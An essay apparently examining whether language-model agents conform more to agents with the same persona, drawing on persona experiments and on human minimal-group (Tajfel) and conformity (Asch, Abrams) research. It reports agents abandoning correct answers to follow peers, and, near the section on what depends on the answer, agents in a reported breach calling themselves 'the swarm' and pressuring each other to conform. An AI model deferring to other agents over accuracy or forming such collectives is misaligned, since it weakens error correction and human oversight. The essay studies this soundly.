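# Do Language-Model Agents Conform More to Agents with the Same Persona? Minimal Groups as a Test

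## The same-persona claim and its rival explanations

A large language model is a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model carries out a task by following written instructions. Developers often run several agents together and let each one read the others' answers. They also often give each agent a persona, which is a short description in its instructions of who it should be. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) and *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) report that an agent more readily replaces its own answer with another agent's when the two have the same or a similar persona. Both papers call this in-group favouritism.

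A sample prompt from Lei and colleagues illustrates the kind of trial behind the claim. The researchers instruct a model to answer as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning and evidence, ask it for the capital of France, and then show it two other agents' answers. A 34-year-old data scientist has answered London, and a 28-year-old artist has answered Paris. The sample lists two possible outputs, not a recorded result, and classes Paris as correct and London as both wrong and in-group favouritism.

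Suppose the engineer answers Paris when alone, but then sides with the data scientist and answers London. It is unclear whether it did so because the two belong to the same group. The prompt says the data scientist "emphasizes analytical thinking and systematic problem-solving", while the artist prefers intuition to technical analysis. A person who didn't know the answer and had to choose between the two might well bet on the data scientist, and another artist might do the same.

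### Receivers, sources and conformity

An agent's only input is text. From its instructions, the question and whatever the other agents wrote, the model computes how probable each possible next word is. Li and colleagues set a persona with one line that names it, followed by an instruction that responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and they mention the other agents' personas in the conversation. Their personas are genders and races; other researchers use professions or characters. Researchers usually assign personas to make agents behave differently from one another, but this works only up to a point. According to *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), studies increasingly find persona prompts unstable, especially when several agents interact.

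In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages. A common type is multi-agent debate. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes it as a cycle in which agents answer the same question, read one another's responses and revise their own. After some rounds, a majority vote decides the group's answer. The receiver is the agent whose answer researchers measure before and after it sees other agents' answers. A source is an agent whose answer the receiver sees. The software engineer is a receiver with two sources.

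Conformity means that the receiver drops its own answer for the one the sources gave, and the conformity rate is the share of trials in which this happens. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, in which the receiver must abandon the answer it gives when alone and adopt the particular wrong answer on which the sources agree. It compares the rate with an identity-neutral baseline, the same trial with no group or persona information about anyone. Other papers use looser definitions. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) counts every question that an agent gets right alone and wrong after seeing wrong answers, even if its new answer is not the one the sources gave. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) writes a "private preference" into the prompt instead of asking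 for a first answer, and checks whether the agent votes against that preference.

Agents also change their answers without seeing anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. Where the five disagreed, the researchers asked each agent to reconsider without showing it any other answer, and 37% of the answers changed. When the agents did see one another's answers, 47% changed, but more than half of those changes came from agents that also switched in the version without peers. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as strict conformity only if the agent keeps its answer when asked to reconsider alone but adopts a source's answer after seeing it. This matters for the same-persona claim because a persona might make a receiver more likely to change its answer even when it sees no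 other agent's answer.

### Following a group and rewarding it

The term "in-group favouritism" comes from research on people, where it often refers to generosity towards one's own group. In Henri Tajfel's minimal group experiments, for example, the experimenters sorted people into groups on arbitrary grounds and measured how they shared out rewards between members of their own group (the in-group) and the other group (the out-group). The same-persona claim is instead about whose answer an agent adopts.

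A decision about who gets a reward has no correct answer, so even if members of the in-group know more, that can't justify a bias toward them. But a question about the capital of France has a correct answer, and a receiver that follows one source over another may be making a sensible guess about who is right. Rewarding someone also doesn't imply following their answers, or vice versa. A person may give money to a friend whose opinions on medicine are worthless, and may take a diagnosis from a doctor they dislike.

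Tajfel's groups were minimal in that the category had no history, contact, shared interest or meaning behind it. Lei and colleagues present their method as an adaptation of his, but they replace his arbitrary labels with similarity between personas, which reintroduces the meaning those labels were meant to remove.

### Informational and normative influence

People follow others partly because others may know better and partly because they want to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) called these informational and normative influence, names still in use. It defines informational influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality" and normative influence as influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*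 gives the everyday example of following a crowd through an airport in the hope that it leads to the baggage carousel for informational influence, and taking up smoking to belong for normative influence.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by removing the audience. Some students judged the lengths of lines aloud, in front of others who gave wrong answers. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons instead went along with fewer of the errors.

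It is unclear what normative influence could mean for a model, since a receiver in a one-off trial never meets the sources again and has no standing to lose. Bito and colleagues define it by how agents respond to particular sentences. Their agents vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple. One sentence specifies whether the ballot is named or secret, and another specifies whether the other voters have inspected the room's wall colour and lighting. The researchers count any increase in conformity from naming the ballot as normative, and any increase from the inspection as informational. Four of their six models conformed more when the ballot was named. This is decent evidence that publicity affects the output, but the effect need not involve anything like a wish for acceptance. A model trained on human writing may just continue the text as a person in a public vote would.

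Asking the model why it switched helps little. Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* that a model's explanations probably reflect the wording of its training text rather than its true motives. They instead give a model clues of known accuracy, along with other advisers' decisions, and estimate how heavily it weighs each. If it gives the advisers more weight than probability theory prescribes, the excess may indicate normative influence.

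Measuring a model's uncertainty is another, weaker way to distinguish informational from normative influence. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asks a model the same question up to 100 times, treats the spread of its answers as its uncertainty, and then has a user suggest a different, wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the paper calls this sycophancy when the earlier answers were all the same and uncertainty-driven conformity when they varied. But Deutsch and Gerard expected an unsure person to be more open to both kinds of influence, so uncertainty-driven conformity can't be equated with informational influence, and we can't tell from a high conformity rate on hard questions which kind caused it.

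Deutsch and Gerard also note in a footnote that members of a group will generally treat one another's judgements as better evidence than a stranger's, because they know more about one another's reliability and have more confidence in one another's intentions. A shared group can therefore raise informational influence as well as normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard saw no reason to expect this among people who have no past together and are all plainly able and trying to answer correctly. Minimal groups come close to fitting that description, which is why arbitrary labels are so useful here.

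### Five explanations for the same choice

Choi and colleagues offer a formula that helps to locate the disagreement. In their model of debate, an agent has some amount of belief in each possible answer, and every answer it reads adds to that belief by a weight that depends on who gave it. When receiver and source disagree, the probability that the receiver adopts the source's answer, minus the probability that it keeps its own, is:

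(belief in the source's answer − belief in own answer + weight of the source − weight of self) ÷ total belief after the update

The difference in belief would remain even if all the answers were anonymous, so identity has its effect through the difference in weights. Choi and colleagues designed this distinction for the labels "self" and "peer", but a persona could also shift the weights, and could do so for quite different reasons.

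The same-persona claim is interesting if agents conform because they share a category. On the categorisation account, placing two agents in the same category is enough to produce favouritism or conformity. A receiver in Group Blue would follow a Blue source over a Green one, even though the colours stand for nothing.

The obvious rival explanation is task content, meaning anything in a persona or message that bears on whether an answer is likely to be right. For example, a receiver may follow the chemist on a chemistry question. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) isolates this kind of cue by separating a source's authority from its accuracy, with friends, experts or other language models as the sources. Guo and colleagues found that models deferred more often to users who appeared to be experts. Such cues are hard to detect because they can favour different sources for different receivers. An instruction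 to value logic and evidence also suggests which sources deserve attention, so an engineer given that instruction may follow the data scientist simply because of it.

Stylistic similarity is how closely a source's message resembles, in wording and manner, what the receiver would write. A receiver with a lawyer's persona might prefer an answer with careful, numbered reasons to one in slang, even without knowing who wrote either. This cannot explain the choice of London, since the data scientist and the artist phrase their answers identically, but it could explain such a choice when agents write whole arguments in character.

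Repetition is a rival explanation that assumes even less. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu et al., 2025) found that models assign higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt, including words picked at random. After "Paris is part of France", for example, a model is more likely to answer "France" when asked which country Tokyo is in. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same for entire sentences across 26 models, with a weaker effect in larger ones. This alone would not favour either source, because both answers, London and Paris, appear in the prompt. But the repeated persona could favour one. If the receiver's instructions contain "nurse" and the prompt also contains "nurse: answer B", a model completing the pattern may produce B again. Neither study tested personas, so this is a conjecture.

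The remaining rival explanation is that receivers follow some personas more than others, whatever their own persona. Suppose all receivers follow sources with the persona "woman" in 60% of trials and sources with the persona "man" in 50%. Receivers with the persona "woman" then follow their own group more than the other, but this isn't favouritism, because receivers with the persona "man" also follow women more. Li and colleagues call this property of a persona trustworthiness, and measure it by how often an agent with no persona conforms to an agent that has one.

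A persona's source effect is how readily agents follow it, whoever the receiver is, and its receiver effect is how readily it gives way, whoever the source is. *Belief in Authority* (2026) shows how easy it is to misread the two together. Its experiments changed only one agent's role name, from a member of the general public to an authority. The apparent deference to authority could have arisen because authority agents hold on to their positions and general-public agents agree too easily with anyone. The same-persona claim needs a match effect, meaning extra conformity when receiver and source share a persona that remains after removing the source and receiver effects. With two personas, the match effect is the average conformity rate of the two matching pairs minus that of the two mixed pairs. In the imaginary case, it is 55% minus 55%, or zero.

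A real match effect would still leave category, task content, style and repetition in play, and several of them could operate at once.

### What depends on the answer

Teams of agents exist partly so that one agent can correct another, which only works if the receiving agent sometimes conforms. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity that Hao and colleagues recorded in their main experiment, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 did the reverse, and the rest exchanged one wrong answer for another. The worry about shared personas is that agents might accept errors from agents with the same persona and ignore corrections from others. If so, a developer who gave every reviewer on a team the same persona would weaken the review without noticing.

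The remedy depends on the cause. If sharing a bare category causes the conformity, hiding the labels should help. If the labels matter because they are relevant to the task, hiding them may remove useful information, since a data scientist may well deserve more weight on a statistics question. If the receiver responds to style, hiding the labels will make little difference because the style remains in the message. If the cause is repetition, the remedy is to reword the prompt. If one persona has a better reputation among all the agents, a more varied team will not prevent it from winning arguments.

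Groups may also form without anyone assigning them. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the agents involved had come to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to conform. If agents invent a group label as they work, no one can remove it from the prompt in advance.

A test of the same-persona claim therefore has to show whether a receiver adopts a source's answer more often because the two share a category. It must hold constant the sources' answers and phrasing, what their personas imply about competence, which words recur in the prompt, and how persuasive each persona is to receivers in general.

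## Human experiments on sharing out points: Tajfel's minimal groups

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. An influential account at the time held that groups turn against each other when their interests conflict. Much of the evidence came from boys' summer camps, where Muzafer Sherif split the boys into two groups with separate quarters and activities, had the groups compete for prizes, and saw hostility grow between them.

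It was unclear whether the competition was necessary. In one of the camps, boys wanted to challenge the other group as soon as they heard it playing nearby, before the staff had arranged any contest. *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, a thesis in social psychology, points out another problem. Sherif's boys had spent more time with their own group, talked to its members more and knew them better, so some of their favouritism may have been ordinary friendship.

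Tajfel and his collaborators therefore planned to start with groups that had almost no features and to add features until discrimination appeared, as Otten (2016) recounts in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*. Participants discriminated even in the initial groups, before any features had been added.

### The procedure

Tajfel described the experiments for a general audience in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). The full report is *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971). The first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol. They came in groups of eight and already knew one another.

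The boys first estimated the number of dots in clusters flashed onto a screen. The experimenters then told each boy privately which of two groups he belonged to. They told some boys that they were overestimators or underestimators, which are neutral labels, and others that their guesses were more or less accurate than other people's, which implies a judgement. The experimenters had actually assigned everyone at random.

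The experimenters then gave the boys a second task, which they presented as unrelated to the dots. Each boy worked alone through a booklet in which he awarded small amounts of money to two other boys at a time. He knew them only by code number and group, as in "member number 51 of the X group". He never awarded money to himself, but he knew that the others were filling in booklets too and that he would be paid according to what they gave him. The two recipients were sometimes both from his own group, sometimes both from the other group, and sometimes one from each.

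Each of these restrictions removed an ordinary reason for favouring someone. A boy couldn't reward his friends because he didn't know who the recipients were, and he couldn't pay himself. The basis for the grouping was also irrelevant to the decision, since being good at counting dots doesn't entitle anyone to more money. In the terms used for language-model agents, the label had no task content.

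The second experiment used 12 paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky instead of dots. The boys judged the paintings, and the experimenters told each boy, again at random, that he belonged with those who preferred one painter or the other. The experimenters also redesigned the choices in the booklet to find out what a boy was trying to achieve when he favoured his group.

### What a chooser gives up

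The booklets contained payoff matrices, each a row of columns with two numbers per column, one for each recipient. The chooser had to pick one column. *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations* reproduces a version that later studies often used. Here the upper number goes to a member of the chooser's own group and the lower number to a member of the other group. The last two rows, which a chooser would not see, give the total and the in-group member's lead.

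| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Out-group member | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| In-group lead | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

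A chooser who wants maximum joint profit, the largest total for the two recipients, picks the column on the far right, which gives them 44 points between them. A chooser who wants maximum in-group profit picks the same column because it gives the in-group member 19 points, the most that member can receive, even though the out-group member receives 25.

Maximum difference means the largest possible lead for the in-group. A chooser who wants this picks the far-left option, which gives the in-group member 7 points and the out-group member 1. The in-group member then gets 12 points fewer than the most available to them, and the two members together get 36 fewer than their highest possible total. Someone who cares about fairness would choose the middle option, which gives each member 13.

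The matrix is clever because someone who wants the most points for their own group and someone who wants the most for everyone would both choose the rightmost option. Each step to the left takes one point from the in-group member and two from the out-group member, so it makes sense only if the chooser cares about the gap between them. Otten gives the example of someone who passes over 12 points for the in-group member and 11 for the out-group member in favour of 11 and 9.

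Other matrices separate other motives. In one, the in-group member's points run from 19 down to 7 while the out-group member's run from 1 up to 25. Here, a chooser showing either kind of favouritism would pick 19 and 1, for a total of 20, while one seeking the most joint profit would pick 7 and 25, for a total of 32. Another matrix keeps the total at 32 and runs from 16 each to 28 for the in-group member and 4 for the out-group member, so the chooser decides only between fairness and favouritism.

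Some people like the middle of any scale, or always drift to one end. To remove such habits, later researchers presented each matrix twice, with the two recipients' rows swapped. In the swapped version of the matrix above, the far right gives the in-group member 25 and the out-group member 19, so joint profit, in-group profit and maximum difference all point right. Number the columns from 0 on the left to 12 on the right, and subtract the chooser's position in the original version from their position in the swapped one:

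pull of maximum difference = position in swapped version − position in original version

A chooser who only wants the largest lead scores 12 − 0 = 12. One who only wants profit for the group scores 12 − 12 = 0, and one who always picks the middle scores 6 − 6 = 0. Like the match effect for personas, this subtraction removes whatever the chooser would have done regardless of who belonged to which group.

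Critics complained that the matrices did not measure the different strategies independently. According to Otten, researchers then developed new matrices and found the same pattern. Simpler measures, such as rating the two groups or dividing a sum freely between them, have also shown favouritism, but with these it is hard to tell whether people want their own group to get as much as possible or to get more than the other group.

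### What the boys did

When the boys chose how to divide points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, 85% in the first experiment and 72% in the second favoured their own group. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the second experiment's matrices had an equal split in the middle. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, a short unsigned summary, the first experiment's matrices had no equal split, so a boy who wanted to be fair had to balance one choice against another.

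In the second experiment, Tajfel and colleagues found that a larger joint total had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Profit for their own group did have an effect, but the clearest influence was the boys' desire to give their own group more than the other, even when this meant their group received less than it could have.

In some choices, both recipients belonged to the same group. Boys came closer to the largest joint total when the two were from their own group than when they were from the other group. They held back money from two out-group members even though nobody in their own group could gain from it.

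Still, most boys did not take the extreme column. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, acknowledge that fairness was also an influential strategy. Average scores make it hard to tell how individual boys chose, because a moderate average could come from every boy compromising a little or from a minority taking the extreme column while the rest chose fairly.

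### From a learned norm to social identity

Tajfel's first explanation, proposed with his colleagues in the 1971 paper, was that the boys had learned a "generic" norm, prevalent in some societies, about how to treat people outside one's group. Schoolboys have presumably played enough team games to learn to side with their own team, and they might apply that rule to any division into teams, even an arbitrary one.

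The norm account may be true, but it doesn't explain why favoring one's own group should outweigh fairness, which the boys had also learned. It also doesn't explain why they would accept fewer points for their own group to get further ahead of the other. Tajfel later replaced it with a theory about motivation, which he developed with John Turner.

Tajfel and Turner define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they feel they belong to. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, and therefore also want to think well of their groups. People can judge a group only by comparing it with other groups, so they try to make their own group come out ahead on some dimension that matters. The theory calls this positive distinctiveness.

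In the minimal group experiment, the groups could differ only in money. A boy who chose 7 points for his own group and 1 for the other, instead of 19 and 25, got less money for his group but put it ahead. Wanting to be ahead explains the preference for maximum difference better than wanting to enrich the group, which would have led him to choose the 19.

Tajfel and Turner describe two further experiments that test the theory. In one, Turner had people divide money or points between themselves and an anonymous other person. They kept relatively less for themselves when the other person was from their own minimal group. In the other, Turner and Brown had children divide payments between their own group and other groups, only some of which were relevant for comparing performance. If the children had cared only about money, a group's relevance should have made no difference. When they could choose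 between favouritism and fairness, they discriminated more against the relevant groups. On other measures, the result depended on the size of the reward, and with low rewards the children discriminated less against the relevant groups. I take this as moderate support for the theory.

Some findings also fit this explanation badly. If people want their group to come out ahead, they should be as willing to fine the other group more as to reward it less. Tajfel and colleagues reported favouritism with both rewards and penalties. But later research, which Otten reviews, found that the bias is mostly limited to handing out good things, and that mere categorisation has no reliable effect when people allocate punishments.

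Otten also discusses a simpler explanation, that people assume a new group resembles them. Since most people think well of themselves, they think well of the group too, without comparing it with another. This would explain why people favor their own group without wanting to beat the other one, but it doesn't obviously explain why anyone would accept fewer points for their own group to get further ahead of the other.

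We can't assume that social identity theory applies to language models, because it explains behaviour mainly by a need for self-esteem, and nobody has shown that a model has one. The experimental design doesn't depend on the theory, though, because an experiment can test whether an arbitrary label changes a choice without explaining why. Turner and others later extended the theory into self-categorisation theory, which also covers conformity.

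### Billig and Tajfel's test of category against similarity

The Klee and Kandinsky groups had some meaning, because a boy who heard that he was in the Klee group learned that its other members shared his taste. People tend to like those who resemble them. Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist, had argued that much apparent prejudice against other races is a reaction to the different beliefs that people assume those races hold. On this view, the boys may have favoured members of their own group because of their shared taste rather than the group itself.

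Billig and Tajfel (1973) addressed this by varying the two things separately. Some boys learned that their picture preferences had decided their assignment, and others learned that chance had. Within each of these conditions, the experimenters either told the boys that they were in groups or gave them code numbers without mentioning groups at all. This makes four cells:

| | The experimenter announces groups | The experimenter does not mention groups |
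|---|---|---|
| **Taste decides** | Similarity and category together, as in the Klee and Kandinsky experiment | Similarity without a category |
| **Chance decides** | Category without similarity | Neither, which serves as a baseline |

The two conditions that matter most are those with only shared taste or only group membership. If similarity causes favouritism, boys should favour those who share their taste even when nobody mentions groups, and should treat everyone alike when a coin toss has sorted them into groups. If group membership causes it, the results should be reversed.

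Tajfel and Turner report that dividing people into openly random groups led to more discrimination than similarity did when there were no groups. *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations* reports high levels of in-group favouritism among boys sorted into groups by a coin toss.

Billig and Tajfel's result is strong evidence that people can favour their own category when they have no reason to think its members are like them. It is weaker evidence about similarity in general, because a shared taste in paintings is a minor similarity. We can't infer from it how group assignment by coin toss would compare with a shared religion or profession.

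The comparison between those two cells also doesn't show whether similarity adds anything once people are in groups. Pinter and Greenwald later compared several ways of forming minimal groups, including the traditional one based on art preferences and an explicitly random one. Otten reports that these two methods produced similar favouritism on all the explicit measures, which covered attitudes, allocations and how strongly people identified with the group. So the pretext about paintings seems to have added little.

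Pinter and Greenwald also ran two conditions in which people were not actually put into a group. In one, people only imagined being assigned to one. In the other, they memorised the names of one group's members but belonged to neither group. Favouritism on the explicit measures was about as strong in both conditions as in the real groups. On an implicit test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or pictures, the people who had memorised names showed the strongest bias.

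If memorising a list of names is enough to make people favour a group, then membership may not be essential, and some apparent loyalty to a category may come from familiarity. This is a side issue in studies of people but a central concern in studies of language models, because a shared label is also a repeated word.

Other researchers tested the role of similarity by making the in-group unattractive. Allen and Wilder (1975) had people deal with in-group members whose beliefs explicitly differed from their own, and Turner and colleagues (1983) grouped people with others they had previously said they disliked. According to *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, participants in both studies still discriminated. If Rokeach's account were right, the favouritism should have disappeared in these cases. People can therefore show favouritism without any similarity, though similarity may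 well strengthen it.

Many persona experiments lack the cell in which a coin toss alone assigns participants to groups. When Lei and colleagues show a software engineer agent an answer from a data scientist and mention no group, the trial belongs in the cell with similarity alone, which had the weaker effect in Billig and Tajfel's study. When two agents are both introduced as nurses, they share both a similarity and a category, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

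### Expecting something in return

Jaap Rabbie, a Dutch psychologist, thought the boys had more at stake than Tajfel supposed. They couldn't pay themselves, but their payment came from other boys' booklets. If a boy expected members of his group to look after one another, it was natural for him to do the same. In an experiment Rabbie published with Schot and Visser in 1989, people who believed that only the out-group would decide their payment gave more to the out-group.

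A boy in Tajfel's experiment had nothing to gain from favouring his own group, because his choices were anonymous and nobody could reward him for them. Toshio Yamagishi's version of the argument, called bounded generalised reciprocity, doesn't depend on the boy calculating correctly. Yamagishi argues that people expect group members to help each other without keeping track of who owes whom, and to benefit from being known as helpful. He suggests that people bring this expectation into the laboratory, where it no longer applies.

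The two accounts differ on who needs to know the groups. If category alone produces favouritism, the chooser should only need to know their own group and the other person's. If favouritism depends on expecting help from fellow members, the other person must also know the chooser's group, because otherwise they can't treat the chooser as a fellow member.

Experimenters can therefore vary what the partner knows. Kajiwara et al. (2022), in *In-group favoritism in minimal groups*, told some participants that their partners knew their group membership and others that they did not. A further condition left this unknown. The groups stay the same across these conditions, so the category alone can't explain a difference in generosity between the first two.

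Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled many cooperation experiments, some with laboratory groups and some with natural ones. Favouritism was stronger when both sides knew each other's group than when only one did, which supports Yamagishi's account. It was also stronger when people's outcomes depended on each other's choices, but some favouritism remained in games without this mutual dependence, such as the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say.

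Expected reciprocity probably explains a good part of the effect, and categorisation probably has a small effect of its own. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues note doubts in recent literature about whether the two can be separated, and they instead studied how favouritism develops as people interact over time. The doubts are understandable, since people who see the word "group" may expect its members to help each other, whatever the instructions say.

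*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* distinguishes more generally between two reasons people may favour their own group. They may care more about its members' welfare, or they may expect its members to behave differently from outsiders. The review finds it unclear how much each contributes. It is similarly unclear why a receiver follows a source with the same persona. The source can't reward the receiver for agreeing, so reciprocity in the narrow sense can't be the reason. But the receiver may still treat the shared label as a sign that the source is more reliable, which is a belief about how the source behaves.

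### Guessing what the experimenter wants

In Tajfel's experiment, an adult told each boy which group he was in, then handed him a booklet that listed people by group. A boy could reasonably have taken this as a hint that groups were supposed to matter. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics, and Gerard and Hoyt argued in 1974 that the boys discriminated because they thought the experimenters expected it.

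Tajfel and Turner replied that an experiment on categories has to mention categories. They also argued that even if a mere hint about groups leads people to discriminate, the objection doesn't explain why people take the hint as an invitation to compete. They could equally have taken it as an invitation to share fairly, or to cooperate in getting as much money as possible out of the experimenters.

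I find the second reply only partly convincing. It shows that the demand explanation is incomplete, but a cultural expectation about what groups are for might be enough to explain the rest. That would fit Tajfel's learned norm and wouldn't support a need for positive distinctiveness.

Tajfel and Turner report that participants, when questioned afterwards, did not agree on the obvious way to behave. Only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and they didn't always act in line with it. Some of Tajfel's boys had thought the obvious thing was to maximise the joint total.

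St Claire and Turner (1982) then tested the explanation directly, in an experiment with three conditions:

- In the control condition, people went through the usual minimal group procedure.
- In the prejudice condition, people went through the same procedure but received explicit cues that the experimenters expected them to discriminate.
- In the prediction condition, people who were not in any group predicted how participants in a typical minimal group experiment would behave.

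The people making predictions expected no in-group favouritism and much more equal sharing than actually occurred. Participants in both the control and prejudice conditions favoured their own group, but those in the prejudice condition did not do so significantly more.

The prejudice condition is hard to interpret on its own. A critic could say that the usual procedure already suggests to participants that they should favour their own group, so a further hint adds nothing. The predictions make this much less plausible, because people who only thought about the situation did not see favouritism as the expected response. The critic could reply that being in a group feels different from thinking about one, and that only people in the group pick up the hint, but this reply would mean accepting that being in a group makes a difference.

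None of this protects an experiment on language models, because a model's training text probably includes many accounts of Tajfel's results, whereas people in 1982 did not generally know what a minimal group experiment was supposed to find. The model could produce favouritism by repeating the pattern in those accounts, and asking it to predict the outcome would not be a neutral check.

### How large the effect is, and where it fails

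Balliet, Wu and De Dreu express the effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). Across all the studies, *d* was 0.32. For each value of *d*, the third column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen decision about an in-group member is more generous than a randomly chosen decision about an out-group member, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% would mean no favouritism.

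| Situation | *d* | Chance that the in-group decision is more generous |
|---|---|---|
| People's outcomes do not depend on each other (e.g. dictator games) | 0.19 | 55% |
| All studies | 0.32 | 59% |
| People's outcomes depend on each other (e.g. social dilemmas) | 0.42 | 62% |

These effects look much smaller than Tajfel's 72% and 85%, but the figures measure different things. Tajfel's percentages count the boys who favoured their own group even slightly, in a booklet that repeatedly put the two groups side by side. *d* also reflects how far people lean and how much they differ from one another.

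The value of 0.19 is the most relevant to the categorisation account, although it also covers groups that aren't arbitrary. At conformity rates near 50%, the same *d* would be a gap of roughly nine or ten percentage points. I see no particular reason to expect an effect of the same size in a language model or in a different task. But if a shared persona raises conformity by much more than ten points, I would suspect that something besides the category is involved.

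Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also concluded that people favored their own group rather than treating the other harshly. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Tajfel's boys, who reduced the out-group's money even when that left their own group with less. The results may differ because the matrices made the comparison between groups obvious, while in many cooperation games a person deals with only one partner at a time.

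The effect also depends on how the experiment is set up. A preliminary study in *The minimal group paradigm* compared two groups with three and found no discrimination when there were three. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (2016), Pechar and Kranton's meta-analysis of minimal group studies, therefore goes too far in describing a human tendency to favour the in-group "in any situation". *The minimal group paradigm* suggests that two groups invite people to think in terms of us and them, and that a third makes this contrast less obvious. An experiment that shows a model one matching label and one opposing label may invite the same contrast.

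Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report in *Minimal Group Effect* that Pechar and Kranton also found more discrimination when researchers presented the grouping as chosen rather than random, or gave members a sense of common fate. Reminders of loyalty or competition also increased discrimination, while an emphasis on equality reduced it. A sentence or two of framing can therefore change how much people discriminate, even among people with the same arbitrary label.

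Most of these studies used students from North America and Europe. In 2014 Falk and colleagues found a stronger bias among Americans than among Japanese participants. The broadest recent test that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe is a 20-country study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), which found in-group favouritism in every country. Its strength varied with how individualistic a society was and with sources of uncertainty such as how effective its government was, sometimes in the opposite direction from what earlier theories predicted.

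## Human experiments on conformity to one's own group

The boys in Tajfel's experiments paid members of their own group more, but that doesn't show whether they would have believed what those members said. The main explanations for the boys' choices don't apply well to conformity. Expecting favors in return gives a boy no reason to agree with anyone about a number of dots. Wanting his group to win may even make him conform less, because in a guessing contest he should take the right answer from whoever has it, and copying a teammate's mistake only helps the other group.

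*The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality* found that children in minimal groups shared no more with their own group than with the other. It adds that the children might still have favoured their own group in helping or liking, because these behaviours correlate poorly with one another. Sharing is probably an even weaker guide to conformity, which requires people to give up their own answer.

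### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch devised the standard conformity experiment and ran it in the United States in the 1950s. A participant sits in a row of people, looks at a reference line and three comparison lines, and says aloud which comparison line matches the reference line. The others in the row are confederates, assistants of the experimenter who pose as participants. On the critical trials, they all give the same wrong answer before the participant answers.

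Asch's task is very easy. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, according to Jetten and Hornsey (2014) in *The line between conformity and resistance*, yet 76% of Asch's participants went along with the wrong majority at least once. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), give the average error rate on his critical trials as 36.8%. Their replication with 210 people found 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. Some people evidently conform because they have no money at stake, but much of the conformity remained when they did.

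Some participants who went along with the majority told Asch that they knew it was wrong but didn't want to look foolish. Others said they had decided that they must be seeing an optical illusion, because so many people were unlikely to all be mistaken. The same wrong answer can therefore come from normative influence in one person and informational influence in another.

When one confederate gives the correct answer, conformity drops from about 32% to 5.5%, according to figures Soffer and colleagues quote from Asch. This doesn't separate the two kinds of influence either, because an ally both keeps the participant from dissenting alone and provides evidence that the participant is seeing correctly.

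Asch didn't vary who the majority were, but he described them as "a group of equals". *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) points out that in most later versions the confederates were strangers, though probably fellow students. Participants who were students themselves may already have seen them as people like themselves. Asch's conformity rate is therefore a questionable identity-neutral baseline, even though nobody mentioned groups.

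### Psychologists and ancient historians

Abrams, Wetherell, Cochrane, Hogg and Turner (1990) added group membership to Asch's task. Their experiment is the usual source for the claim that people conform to their own group, and researchers have since copied its design for language models. The teaching site InThinking describes the procedure and results in its summary, *Abrams et al (1990)*.

The participants were 50 undergraduates on an introductory psychology course. Each sat in a row with three confederates, whom the experimenter introduced as students from a prestigious university. The experimenter told some participants that the confederates were first-year psychology students (the in-group) and told others that they studied ancient history (the out-group). The confederates all gave the same wrong answer in nine of the 18 trials.

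The researchers also varied whether the confederates would learn the participant's answer. In the public condition, everyone answered aloud, and the participant answered last. In the private condition, the experimenter claimed to need her hands free for the computer and asked the person sitting nearest to write down the answers. This person was always the real participant, who heard the confederates' answers and then wrote down their own without saying it aloud.

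The table gives the average number of wrong answers that participants adopted, out of nine.

| Who the confederates were | Participant answers aloud | Participant answers privately |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (in-group) | 5.23 (58%) | 3.00 (33%) |
| Ancient history students (out-group) | 0.75 (8%) | 2.33 (26%) |

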